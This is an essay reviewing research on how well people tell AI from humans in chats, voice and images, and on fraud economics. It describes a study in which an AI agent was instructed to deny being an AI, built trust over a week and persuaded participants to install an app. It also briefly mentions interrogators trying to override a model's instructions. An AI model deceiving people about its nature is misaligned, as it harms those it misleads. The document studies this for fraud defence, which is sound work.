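People can tell bots from humans to some extent even in very short chats. *Human or Not?* (2023) reports on an online game that attracted more than 1.5 million users in its first month. Players chatted for two minutes and then decided whether their partner was human. They recognised 73% of the humans and, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 60% of the bots, which gives a d′ of about 0.87. Di Maio and colleagues also ran a small test in which 17 people and 19 language models chatted in groups of four for three minutes. People still sometimes took a model for a human. These games used different models and rules from Jones and Bergen's, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of conversation length.

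The 15-minute games are better evidence. Interrogators exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness, compared with 8 in the shorter games, but still picked GPT-5 as the human 59.3% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 55.6%. GPT-5 may have scored lower than GPT-4.5 because of the extra time or because it is a different model. Only LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA played both lengths. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's win rate fell from 64.7% to 55.6% and ELIZA's from 27.4% to 16.8%. Either drop alone could be chance, but together they suggest that ten more minutes lower an AI's win rate by roughly ten percentage points.

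Longer conversations seem to have affected the two systems differently. If every minute of conversation provides fresh evidence, d′ should grow with the square root of the time. For ELIZA, this predicts a win rate of about 15% after 15 minutes, close to the actual 17%. Interrogators initially chose LLaMa as the human more often than the real person, and the extra time only brought them back towards an even split. The argument that an impostor will probably be caught if there are many chances to discover it therefore fits ELIZA better than a language model with a good persona, at least over 15 minutes.

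One experiment appears to contradict these results. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) brought people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand into a laboratory for three-party games with no time limit. The AI witness was GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023. In 37 games, only one interrogator mistook it for the human. The median game lasted about 12 minutes. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims that AI has passed the Turing test are premature, and suggest that shorter time limits may explain the passes reported in other studies.

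The evidence that longer games make the computer easier to identify is weak. In Temtsin and colleagues' own analysis, the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. Interrogators made only one mistake about the computer, so the analysis could not have found much, but the few games that ended within five minutes all led to correct answers. Jones and Bergen's longer games lasted 15 minutes, more than the median in Canterbury, and interrogators still could not pick out the models with personas. Temtsin and colleagues also describe an earlier three-party test in which interrogators caught ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten, even though they had only seven minutes.

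The model and its prompt are a more likely cause. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed, and its prompt specified formal language, almost the opposite of Jones and Bergen's slangy young character. The prompt also gave it the role of a student at the University of Canterbury, so interrogators could ask about local details that it was unlikely to know. The interrogators had practised using the chat interface, and each played only one game, in a room set aside for it, which may have helped them concentrate. Testing a current model with a good persona under the same conditions would show how much of the result was due to GPT-4-Turbo and its prompt.

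Temtsin and colleagues also ran the game that Turing used as his benchmark, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators took a median of 24 minutes, twice as long as with the computer, but were right in only 16 of 37 games, no better than guessing. More time helps only if the conversation contains useful clues and the interrogator recognises them.

None of these experiments shows what happens when a warned judge talks to an AI for hours or days. Jones and Bergen think such tests would better indicate how models would perform in long-running frauds. A week-long chat study, covered in the next section, did not warn its participants. The 15-minute result is therefore weak evidence about a romance fraud that lasts for months. It is more relevant to a conversation with a supposed bank employee, which may well end within 15 minutes.

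### Asking better questions

Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games mostly chatted. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things such as opinions, emotions or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective at telling humans from AI. Models learn from a lot of text about experiences such as being in love, so these may be easy for them to imitate.

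Interrogators did best when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions. Few of them did this, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tactics worked or whether better interrogators happened to use them. People are unlikely to try these tactics on someone they believe is human, because a customer who sends gibberish to a real bank employee will seem confused or rude.

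People can use shared knowledge more easily in ordinary conversation. The students were more accurate than the Prolific participants against every AI witness, possibly because they could ask about campus life or the latest slang. But they judged GPT-4.5, rather than a fellow student, to be the human in 69% of games. Close friends and relatives have much more to ask about, so a particular person should be harder to imitate than an unspecified student.

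Being able to ask questions also seems to help people tell an AI from a human. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people read transcripts of other people's Turing tests and judged GPT-4 to be human more often than the real people. When interrogators questioned a single witness themselves, as in the experiment described above, they judged the real people to be human more often than GPT-4. This matters for anyone who reads a conversation afterwards, such as a moderator or a worried relative, because they can't follow up a suspicious answer.

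Evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people detect AI. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. In an earlier public experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at detecting AI. Players in that experiment learned after every round whether they had talked to a human or an AI, while Jones and Bergen's participants received no feedback. Practice may therefore improve people's judgment only if they find out when they are wrong.

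AI answers still contain clues that a skilled judge can find. In Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues' *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), more than 3,800 people took part in experiments that compared short written answers from a human and an AI. Participants' ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′ (where 0 is chance), was 1.10 to 1.36 for GPT-4 but only 0.27 to 0.77 for GPT-5. A simple statistical model identified the source of the GPT-5 answers with 92.5% accuracy, using features such as punctuation and typing errors. GPT-5 was also a much better judge than people, with a d′ of about 2.

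Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study did better when asked which answer came from the AI than when asked which came from the human. Jones and Bergen asked their interrogators to pick the human, so the interrogators might have done somewhat better if asked to pick the AI. But Zhao and colleagues used single answers about short stories, and the clues in those answers may be weaker in a chat with a model that has an informal persona. In both this study and Yan and colleagues' group chats, people missed differences that software could measure, so better training or software could make it harder for the same AI to pass.

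### Voices and group discussions

In a spoken conversation, an AI has to get its timing, tone and emotion right as well as its words. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech. Volunteers recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with them. Then 397 people listened to these and other recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human, but they could not ask questions themselves.

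No system came close to passing. The best conversational system, Kimi-K1.5 in English, was judged human 30.8% of the time, while real speakers were judged human 86.7% of the time in English and 70.0% in Chinese. Nari-TTS scored higher, at 37.8%, but it read out prepared dialogues and did not converse. The systems' replies made sense and remained consistent, but their rhythm and intonation were too regular and their emotion was unconvincing. They also agreed, apologised and thanked people too much. Listeners who knew most about AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew least.

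Despite these results, artificial voices can be hard to recognise in some settings. As the previous section described, people often fail to notice that a short voice clone is artificial, and producing one convincing sentence is easier than holding a conversation. Kimi-K1.5's score in English corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.6. A listener with that sensitivity who doubted only 1 in 100 genuine speakers would still accept Kimi-K1.5 as human about three-quarters of the time.

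Longer recordings did not clearly help listeners, but the recordings lasted only 20 to 60 seconds, which is too narrow a range to show what would happen in a ten-minute call. Li and colleagues also evened out the pauses and removed recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI, so listeners might have caught the systems more often in a live call. However, the systems date from 2024 and 2025, and the voice systems of late 2026 may be considerably more convincing.

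Written group discussions are much easier to imitate. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite every comment in real Reddit discussions, keeping the order of replies and the approximate length of each comment. In May 2025, 203 people compared the real and artificial versions side by side. They mistook the artificial version for the real one 39% of the time overall, with error rates of 44% for Llama 3 70B and 34% for GPT-4o. Both models had only general instructions to behave like Reddit users, with no individual personas, so these figures may underestimate how convincing they could be.

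Bouleimen and colleagues expected longer discussions to be easier to recognise, but found no overall effect of length. People did significantly better with eight comments than with one, but their accuracy was close to chance with 16. They may have stopped reading carefully, which could have offset the benefit of the extra clues. Among the most accurate participants, more than four in five mentioned style as a clue, such as writing that was too polished or polite. A few comments can be enough to reveal differences in style, which may be why adding more did not help consistently.

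In these experiments, the medium made more difference than time. Extending a text chat from five to 15 minutes lowered win rates by at most about ten points, and models with good personas still passed. No speech system passed, even in recordings of under a minute. Skilled questioning probably helps more than extra time, but nobody has tested how well trained interrogators do against current models. AI's difficulty with live speech protects people only in spoken conversations, and an impostor who makes the first contact can usually choose text.

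## How much do people miss when they are not looking for a fake?

The judges in these experiments expect fakes, usually encounter them in about half the trials, and have nothing else to focus on. Someone who picks up the phone at work has none of these advantages, so laboratory scores may overstate how well people protect themselves in everyday life.

In an experiment by Kober and colleagues, which Ramos includes in his review, 21 women chatted by text with a human or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. With so few participants, the true gap could be much smaller, but the observed gap of 33 points is far larger than the difference of about ten points that ten extra minutes of questioning made in the Turing tests.

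### A week of chat with an undisclosed AI

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, ran a longer experiment with people who had no reason to suspect an AI. They were studying romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One was a person from the university, trained by the researchers. The other was an AI agent, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that was told to deny being an AI. Both followed a plan, based on real scam scripts, that moved from small talk to more personal subjects. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

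Participants trusted the AI more than the human, both overall (p = .007) and emotionally (p = .004), but did not rate it as clearly more reliable (p = .076). They also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% installed it for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

Those percentages correspond to about ten people and four people. Whether the gap could be chance depends on how many people complied with both partners. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, chance is unlikely to explain the gap (p is about .03), but if none of them did, it plausibly could (p is about .18). The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app that its character had been talking about since day five, while the human recommended a puzzle app. The result shows that an AI could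 hold people's trust for a week without their realising what it was, but not that it would outperform an experienced fraudster, because the human partners had only six hours of training and were chatting as part of their ordinary jobs.

A larger study supports the finding about trust. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students exchange answers to questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came either from real students or from PaLM 2, an older Google model. When the questions were personal and participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students, apparently because its answers contained more self-disclosure. Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that people would feel closer to the human partners.

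The students and the model had written all their answers before these conversations began, so no partner could respond to anything a participant said. Yet of the 359 people recruited for the first part of the study, the researchers excluded only six for doubting that the exchange was live. The format helped hide this, because partners took turns answering set questions and had little need to refer to each other's answers. A participant who tried to ask a question of their own might have noticed quickly.

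### Unused clues

Some of Gressel's participants had doubts about the AI during the week, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was human. The AI also made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time. Simple excuses, such as being forgetful that day, were enough to reassure them. One participant asked whether their partner was using AI to write his replies, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

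At the end, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI and asked which. Of the 22 participants, 20 chose correctly. Guessing would do that well about once in 16,500 attempts. The formula for side-by-side choices in the previous section gives a d′ of about 1.9, well above what warned judges achieve with most recent AI voices and videos.

Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious once you know it happened. On their account, participants looked back at oddities they had ignored or excused and now saw them as signs of a machine. This may be how it felt to them, but it doesn't explain why they picked the right partner. The researchers had not yet told them which partner was the AI, and they could have found oddities in either conversation. Twenty of them chose correctly, so the two conversations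 must have differed in ways they had noticed and could remember.

A simpler explanation is that the clues were there all week but participants had no reason to use them. Someone with a d′ of 1.9 who was willing to doubt only 1 in 100 genuine partners would still accept the AI about two-thirds of the time. Once the researchers had told participants that one of their two partners was an AI, they only had to choose the more suspicious one and no longer risked insulting a real person when there was no AI to find.

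However, 20 out of 22 probably overstates how many people would have caught the AI if the researchers had warned them on the first day. The message that revealed the deception said the AI had been designed to build trust, which was a strong hint that it was the warmer and more attentive partner. Participants also had a human to compare it with. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, 92 people who had chatted with a health chatbot called HeartBot were asked what they thought it was, and 34% said it was human. This is only a loose comparison because HeartBot was a different system, but it suggests that people can remain mistaken even when asked directly.

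The imitation won more trust than a human even though 20 out of 22 people could pick it out, which is some of the best evidence for the first-glance view. But the sample was small and came mainly from one university's community. Participants had to chat every day, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have ignored a stranger's first message. The partners also introduced themselves as members of the study team, which gave participants a good reason to trust them. On the other hand, Gressel and colleagues argue that typical fraud victims are less familiar with technology and might be easier to deceive, which would make the real danger greater.

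The stakes were also low, and installing a harmless app gives people little reason to reconsider who they are dealing with. A defender of the threshold view could say that a request for money would have made participants think back over the week, much as the researchers' announcement did, and that many would then have recognised the AI. The experiment can't rule this out. But fraudsters gain the victim's trust before asking for money, and participants accepted poor excuses even when they were already suspicious.

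### Why people don't look

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this kind of behaviour with his truth-default theory. According to the theory, people usually believe a message without considering whether it is honest, until something makes them suspicious, such as a contradiction, an obvious motive for lying or a warning from someone else. If the trigger is weak, or the other person explains it away, they go back to believing. Levine sees this as a sensible habit, since most people are honest most of the time and constant doubt would make it very hard to cooperate with anyone.

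The week-long chats fit this description well. The AI's mistakes raised suspicion, an excuse removed it, and the conversation continued. If the theory is right, an impersonation only has to avoid raising serious suspicion to pass a first glance, which is much easier than passing a deliberate inspection.

However, the theory is about whether people are lying, not whether they are human. People may assume that a fluent partner is human because, until recently, no machine could hold such a conversation. That assumption could weaken as people get used to AI, and the growing mistrust of genuine recordings in Müller and Choong's listening game may be an early sign.

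An experiment can also reverse people's usual assumption that an image is real. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) invited visitors to a public website to tell photographs from AI-made images. At first, participants called 63% of the images fake, though this fell after they had seen a few. Some of that suspicion may have been justified, because the researchers did not balance real and AI-made images during the first few months. Even so, people normally suspect far fewer of the pictures they see online.

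### Rare fakes and quick looks

People who are looking for something are still likely to miss it if it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly with visual searches, such as checking images of luggage for forbidden items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and drivers are more likely to miss a hazard when hazards become rare.

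Rarity seems to change people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to see it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell whether a target was present did not reliably change. This supports the earlier assumption that people who rarely meet a fake will accuse very few callers. The true shift may be smaller than the average, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished.

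Inattention is another possible reason. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the displays contained a target. They tested 60 people and concluded that observers miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. A cautious observer might see something odd and decide it isn't enough to act on, whereas a distracted one might not see it at all.

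The effect also appears with fraudulent messages. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Each person in the 1% group would have received only about three attacks, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Sawyer and Hancock describe this as a paradox for security software, because the more attacks a filter removes, the worse people become at catching the rest.

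It is unclear how strongly this applies outside the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without such feedback, people in some sorting tasks instead start to count more things as targets when real targets become rare. Everyday feedback is uneven, because most genuine callers eventually prove to be genuine, which reinforces trust, while a successful fraud may go unnoticed for weeks.

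Viewing time also affects accuracy. Pavão found that people who answered quickly in his test of Midjourney images did about as well as if they had guessed, and that slower answers were more accurate. But the slower participants may simply have been more careful people. Kamali and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning viewing times of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit, and found that people were less accurate when they had less time. Their study used images from 2024 generators, and participants were right about three-quarters of the time overall.

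Even a one-second look in that experiment was more attentive than an ordinary glance, because participants knew how long they would have and pressed a button when they were ready. Pavão points out that people scrolling through social media often judge an image in a fraction of a second without wondering whether it is artificial. Email gets little more attention in many workplaces, where people often read it under time pressure while doing other things, according to *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*.

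### What constant suspicion would cost

If people treated every call as a possible fake, most of the callers they doubted would be genuine. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is fake, and a listener recognises 80% of fakes but mistakes 20% of genuine calls for fakes. Out of 100,000 calls, the listener would flag 80 of the 100 fakes and 19,980 of the 99,900 genuine calls. Only 80 of the 20,060 flagged calls, or about 0.4%, would be fake.

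The same listener would seem much more reliable in an experiment. The table shows how the results change with the share of calls that are fake (the base rate).

| Share of calls that are fake | Share of flagged calls that are fake | Genuine callers doubted for each fake caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (typical experiment) | 80% | 0.25 |
| 1 in 5 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 250 |

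Detection software is also less reliable when fakes are rare. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) considers a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of the flagged essays are AI-written. If only 1% are, the figure drops to about 16%, and the other 84% of flagged essays are false accusations against students.

Someone who gets ten calls a day would doubt about 730 genuine callers a year to catch about three fakes. In the hypothetical fraud described earlier, 1% of the people who accept the fake voice pay, losing $2,000 each, so accepting a fake costs an average of $20. Catching three would save about $60 a year, or roughly eight cents for every genuine caller doubted, and few people would think that worth the trouble of ringing back a colleague or questioning a relative.

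For the 1 person in 100 who would pay, however, the same suspicion saves about $8 for each genuine caller doubted, which could easily justify a quick check. But people seldom know in advance that they would fall for a fraud. A habit of trusting callers can therefore make sense for most people and still leave a few exposed to serious losses, even from fakes they could have recognised.

People wrongly suspect fewer genuine callers when they reserve suspicion for situations in which fraud is more common. If 1 in 5 calls asking for an urgent transfer were fake, half of the listener's suspicions about those calls would be correct. The listener could also ring back on a number they already had, which would work however good the imitation was. This partly supports the threshold view, because people can protect themselves without examining every call. But they would be protected by noticing the request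 and checking it, and a more convincing voice would make little difference to someone who always did so.

### Do warnings and training help?

A warning about a particular conversation seems to help most. Kober's participants did much better when they knew that their partner might be an AI, and *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment in which telling people to expect artificial faces improved some of their judgments. Such a warning gives people a reason to suspect a particular partner or picture. A general campaign only tells them that fakes exist, and any given call is still very likely to be genuine.

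General suspicion can also make people reject genuine messages. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants sorting emails threw away 66% of the phishing messages (fraudulent emails that try to obtain information or access) and 22% of the genuine ones. People who were better at recognising phishing tended to be worse at recognising genuine emails (r = −.29), which suggests that some were simply more suspicious. At that rate, someone who received 50 genuine emails a day would throw away 11. Few people could do their jobs that way, so most would probably soon become less suspicious.

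Knowing more about the problem can have a similar effect. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with fake news were somewhat more inclined to think that a machine had written a text (r = 0.20), but hardly more accurate. Vigilance may also wear off. Participants' accuracy at recognising false news fell from 71% in their first ten judgments to 61% by the time they had made 20 to 30, although their accuracy at recognising AI writing stayed at about 56%. Loth and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, partly because some participants stopped earlier than others.

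Workplace training has a disappointing record against phishing, which, like AI impersonation, reaches people while they are busy with something else. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* summarises a large study in which 56% of users failed at least one simulated attack. The failure rate ranged from 1.8% to 30% depending on the lure, the message that invites people to click. An organisation could therefore make its staff look well or badly trained by its choice of lure. Shaila Rana, a member of the engineering association IEEE, argues in an IEEE article (2025) that realistic practice with immediate feedback would work better than generic simulated emails, but the article presents this as advice rather than a tested result.

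Research on rare targets gives some support to practice with feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to stop people missing rare targets, including making them answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was adding short periods in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. Afterwards, people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Regular practice with simulated fakes might keep people alert in the same way, but it would also lead them to wrongly suspect more genuine callers.

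People still felt some closeness to their conversation partner when Kleinert and colleagues told them it was an AI, though they felt less close and wrote shorter answers. A warning that comes after weeks of friendly messages may therefore convince someone that their partner is an AI without entirely ending their attachment.

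## Why would a fraudster send an unconvincing first message?

Suspicion is a burden for ordinary people because most of their callers are genuine. Fraudsters have a similar problem, because most of the people they contact will never pay. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, examined the consequences in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). The paper is about advance-fee fraud, in which someone promises a fortune and then asks for payments to release it. It is also called 419 fraud, after the article on fraud in the Nigerian criminal code. Many of these emails tell a story so far-fetched that most readers delete them at once, and Herley argues that this can help the fraudster.

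### The fraudster's sums

Herley's model has a population of N people, of whom M are viable targets, meaning that they would yield money if the fraudster pursued them. The victim density, d, is M divided by N. The fraudster makes a net gain of G by pursuing a viable target and loses C, which is mostly time, by pursuing anyone else. A non-viable target whom the fraudster pursues is a false positive. Someone who believes the story for three weeks but backs out before paying is also a false positive, and one who takes up a lot of the fraudster's time.

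The fraudster can't see who is viable but can make a rough guess from clues such as where people live, what they do and whether they have fallen for a fraud before. Herley combines the clues into one score, and the fraudster pursues everyone who scores above some cut-off. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable targets whom the fraudster pursues. The false positive rate, fp, is the share of everyone else whom the fraudster pursues. They work like the hit rate and false-alarm rate from signal detection theory, except that the fraudster is now the observer. The expected return is:

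expected return = (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

The simplest strategy is to pursue everybody, which makes both rates equal to 1. That is profitable only if:

d > C ÷ (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable targets, for example, the gain from each viable target has to be more than 99 times the cost of a fruitless pursuit for the fraud to be profitable.

When pursuing everybody doesn't pay, the fraudster has to choose. Lowering the cut-off brings in more viable targets and more false positives, but in changing proportions. The people with the highest scores are mostly good prospects, and each further step down the list adds fewer viable targets for every false positive. On a graph of tp against fp, the curve therefore starts steep and flattens out. Lowering the cut-off is worthwhile as long as the extra gain, d × G for each unit of tp, exceeds the extra cost, (1 − d) × C for each unit of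 fp. The best place to stop is where the two are equal, which is where the curve has this slope:

slope = ((1 − d) ÷ d) × (C ÷ G)

If viable targets become rarer or mistakes more expensive, the required slope rises and the fraudster has to be choosier.

### What happens when victims are rare

In Herley's main example, a viable target yields nine times what a fruitless pursuit costs. The fraudster is fairly good at sorting people, ranking a randomly chosen viable target above a randomly chosen non-viable one 90% of the time (a d′ of about 1.8). The table shows the best strategy at two victim densities, with profits based on a $10 cost per fruitless pursuit and a $90 yield per viable target.

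| | 1 person in 10 is viable | 1 person in 100 is viable |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the best cut-off | 1 | 11 |
| Viable targets pursued | 81.8% | 34% |
| Other people pursued | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Victims per 100,000 people | 8,180 | 340 |
| Fruitless pursuits per 100,000 people | about 16,400 | about 1,300 |
| Profit at the best cut-off | about $572,000 | about $18,000 |
| Profit from pursuing everybody | $0 | −$900,000 |

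The last column has a tenth as many viable targets but only about 1/24 as many victims, because the fraudster also has to leave most of the remaining viable targets alone. A fraudster who kept the old cut-off would find 818 victims instead of 340, but would waste effort on about 18,000 other people and lose roughly $107,000.

The decline gets steeper as potential victims become rarer. Herley calculates that if a successful attack earns 100 times what a failed one costs, a drop in the density of potential victims from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million cuts the number of people defrauded about a thousandfold.

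Even if one success would pay for many failures, the fraudster may run out of money before having one. If each pursuit costs $20 and a success gains 1,000 times that, Herley puts the chance of using up a $10,000 budget without finding a victim at about 60%. This is too pessimistic, because it assumes that everyone the fraudster pursues is as unlikely to pay as the least promising person worth pursuing. If 1 person in 10,000 is viable and the fraudster sorts people as well as in the table, about 1 pursuit in 400 succeeds on average and the chance of finding nobody is nearer 30%, which is still a serious risk for a small operation.

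The fraudster could also try to get better at identifying people who will pay. But learning to do this requires many examples of people who have paid, and these are scarcest when victims are rare. Herley calls this a Catch-22. An easy way around it is to get people to sort themselves.

### How a bad story sorts people

On a website that collects scam emails, Herley found that 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Senegal or another West African country. The senders could easily have named somewhere else, since they already invent stolen millions, corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes, often in a second language, so Herley doesn't accept that they are simply stupid. When he began typing "Nigeria" into Google in 2011, one of the five suggested searches was "Nigerian Scam", so anyone who wanted as many replies as possible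 would have avoided the word.

Sending the first email to another thousand people costs almost nothing, but replies cost money because everyone who answers needs individual attention, perhaps for weeks. Herley argues that since the fraudster can't observe gullibility, the best approach is to send an email that only gullible people will answer. Other people drop out before taking up the fraudster's time, because they have seen the story before, look it up or ask a sensible relative. Herley expects a more believable email to attract more replies, including more from viable targets, but still earn less.

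Suppose a fraudster emails a million people, 100 of whom are viable victims. A believable email gets replies from 60 of them and from 20,000 other people. A far-fetched one gets replies from only 30 of them and 200 others. If each victim yields $2,000 and each fruitless conversation costs $20, the believable email loses $280,000 and the far-fetched one earns $56,000. The believable email loses money because it draws too many replies from people who won't pay. It would be the more profitable of the two if a fruitless conversation cost less than about $3, which matters now that language models can hold the conversations. In the simulated marketplace scams in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

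The far-fetched email also leaves 70 of the 100 viable people unharmed. Some of them would have paid, but the cost of conversation deters the fraudster from sending a more convincing email that they might answer.

Herley's argument partly supports the first-glance view, because a fraud can make money even when nearly everyone rejects its opening message. However, people who delete a Nigerian email doubt its story but seldom doubt that a human wrote it. A flawed voice clone or portrait would be useful in the same way only if the people who overlooked the flaws were also more likely to pay. Someone may miss an odd accent because the line is bad or children are shouting nearby, and still refuse to send money. A fraudster therefore has a better reason to tell an unlikely story than to use a poor imitation.

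After a far-fetched opening has driven away the doubters, the fraudster still needs a convincing performance to keep everyone who is left believing until they pay. A better imitation at this stage could make more people viable. By the table's figures, if the share of viable people rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, there would be about 24 times as many victims. Holders of the threshold view could cite this as a way for harm to grow much faster than the quality of the imitation. But the growth comes from the number of people who would pay, and the model doesn't require full indistinguishability for that number to rise.

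### Do scammers really do this?

Herley counted emails but had no figures on which ones made money. In *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, published by Cognition and Culture, Radu Umbres considers this perhaps the weakest point of the argument. Inboxes may be full of Nigerian emails from beginners who rarely succeed, while a few people with better stories make most of the money. The familiar format would then be "the weapon of the weak scammer" rather than a filter.

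Umbres also suggests more ordinary reasons for mentioning Nigeria. The first successful scammers were probably Nigerian, and their friends and relatives copied them, which would also explain why neighbouring countries appear so often. Local knowledge also helps when victims travel to check that the business is real. In one story Umbres heard, con artists received an American in government offices, and one of them played a minister. A Nigerian gang would find that much harder to stage in Romania.

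Copying and filtering could both contribute to the use of unconvincing emails. Herley thinks fraudsters find the best cut-off by trial and error more often than by analysis. If far-fetched emails earn more, scammers who imitate successful colleagues will spread them, even if no one understands why they work. But imitation would spread a mediocre format just as well if it came first. We would need success rates for different emails to tell whether filtering plays a part.

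If Umbres is right about weak scammers, their far-fetched emails might still do the public some good. *The Economics of Scams* (Miles and Pyne, 2017) analyses a market in which failed attempts by low-ability scammers put people on their guard before they meet a more skilled one. In that market, law enforcement that deters only the weak scammers can increase the number of victims.

Umbres proposes checking where the senders really are, because Herley's explanation would gain support if many scammers outside Nigeria falsely claimed to be there. Krebs on Security (2013) reported on a service that stored keystrokes recorded on other people's computers, and found that many of the people recorded were themselves Nigerian 419 scammers. So plenty of these scammers do work from Nigeria, and many of their emails may be truthful about that. This fits the explanations based on copying and local knowledge,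 but it doesn't answer Herley's question of why people who lie about everything else don't lie about this.

The security consultant Davi Ottenheimer disagrees with Herley about who the victims are. In a blog post also called *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, he says that the victims he and his mother, an anthropologist, learned about while studying 419 emails were mainly well-educated people such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. They were used to taking risks successfully and trusted their own judgment over their families' warnings. Some used money they had borrowed or taken from people who had trusted them with it. On this account, mentioning Nigeria works because people have unrealistic ideas about the country, and confident people don't notice how little they know.

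This is a good objection to the word "gullible", but the model still holds as long as the people who reply are unusually likely to pay, whether from naivety or from overconfidence. *Call to Claim your Prize* links the benefits and risks people see in a mass-mailed scam to their intention to respond, so some who reply may not be fooled and could be treating an unlikely offer much like a lottery ticket.

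### What later studies found

Later research bears on parts of Herley's argument, though none of the following studies compared the earnings of believable and far-fetched emails.

Jakobsson and Yen (2015), in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?*, asked 107 people to identify the main risk in eight emails. People did best on the two traditional Nigerian scams. On four targeted scams, such as replies to an advert the recipient had posted, 42% to 63% gave answers the researchers classed as naive. This confirms that the traditional story puts most people off, as Herley's argument requires. The experiment can't show whether the people who remain are more likely to pay, because nobody had the chance to.

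Jakobsson and Yen believe that more realistic scams are replacing the ones that tip people off. They also came across a practical reason for this when they sent old scam emails to test accounts set up to reply automatically. The replies failed in two of the three Gmail accounts. About 90% of the scams reached the inbox of the Gmail account that replied, compared with only about 2% for the other two. Three accounts is a small sample, but if filters treat replies as a sign that a sender is trustworthy, an email that hardly anyone answers will also reach fewer of the people who would have paid.

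If implausible offers filter out poor prospects, people who respond to them should be more likely to lose something than people who respond to plausible offers. Modic and Anderson (2015), in *It's All Over but the Crying*, surveyed 6,609 people about ten kinds of online fraud. Only about 1% found advance-fee offers plausible. Of the 146 people who had responded to one, 57 (39%) lost something, as did 78 (45%) of the 172 who had responded to a lottery scam. Offers of a free antivirus scan seemed plausible to 8% of people, but only 63 (15%) of the 427 who had responded lost anything.

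So far this is what Herley would predict. But fraudulent auctions were also among the more plausible schemes, and 325 of the 407 people who responded to one (80%) lost something. Across all ten kinds of fraud, plausibility had almost no relation to the share of responders who lost something (r is about −0.1). This comparison is rough, because the participants were readers of a BBC website who chose to take part, and a loss could mean wasted time or hope as well as money. The frauds also differ in many ways apart from plausibility. For instance, an auction fraud needs only one payment from someone who already wants to buy, while an advance-fee fraud has to keep its victim interested for much longer.

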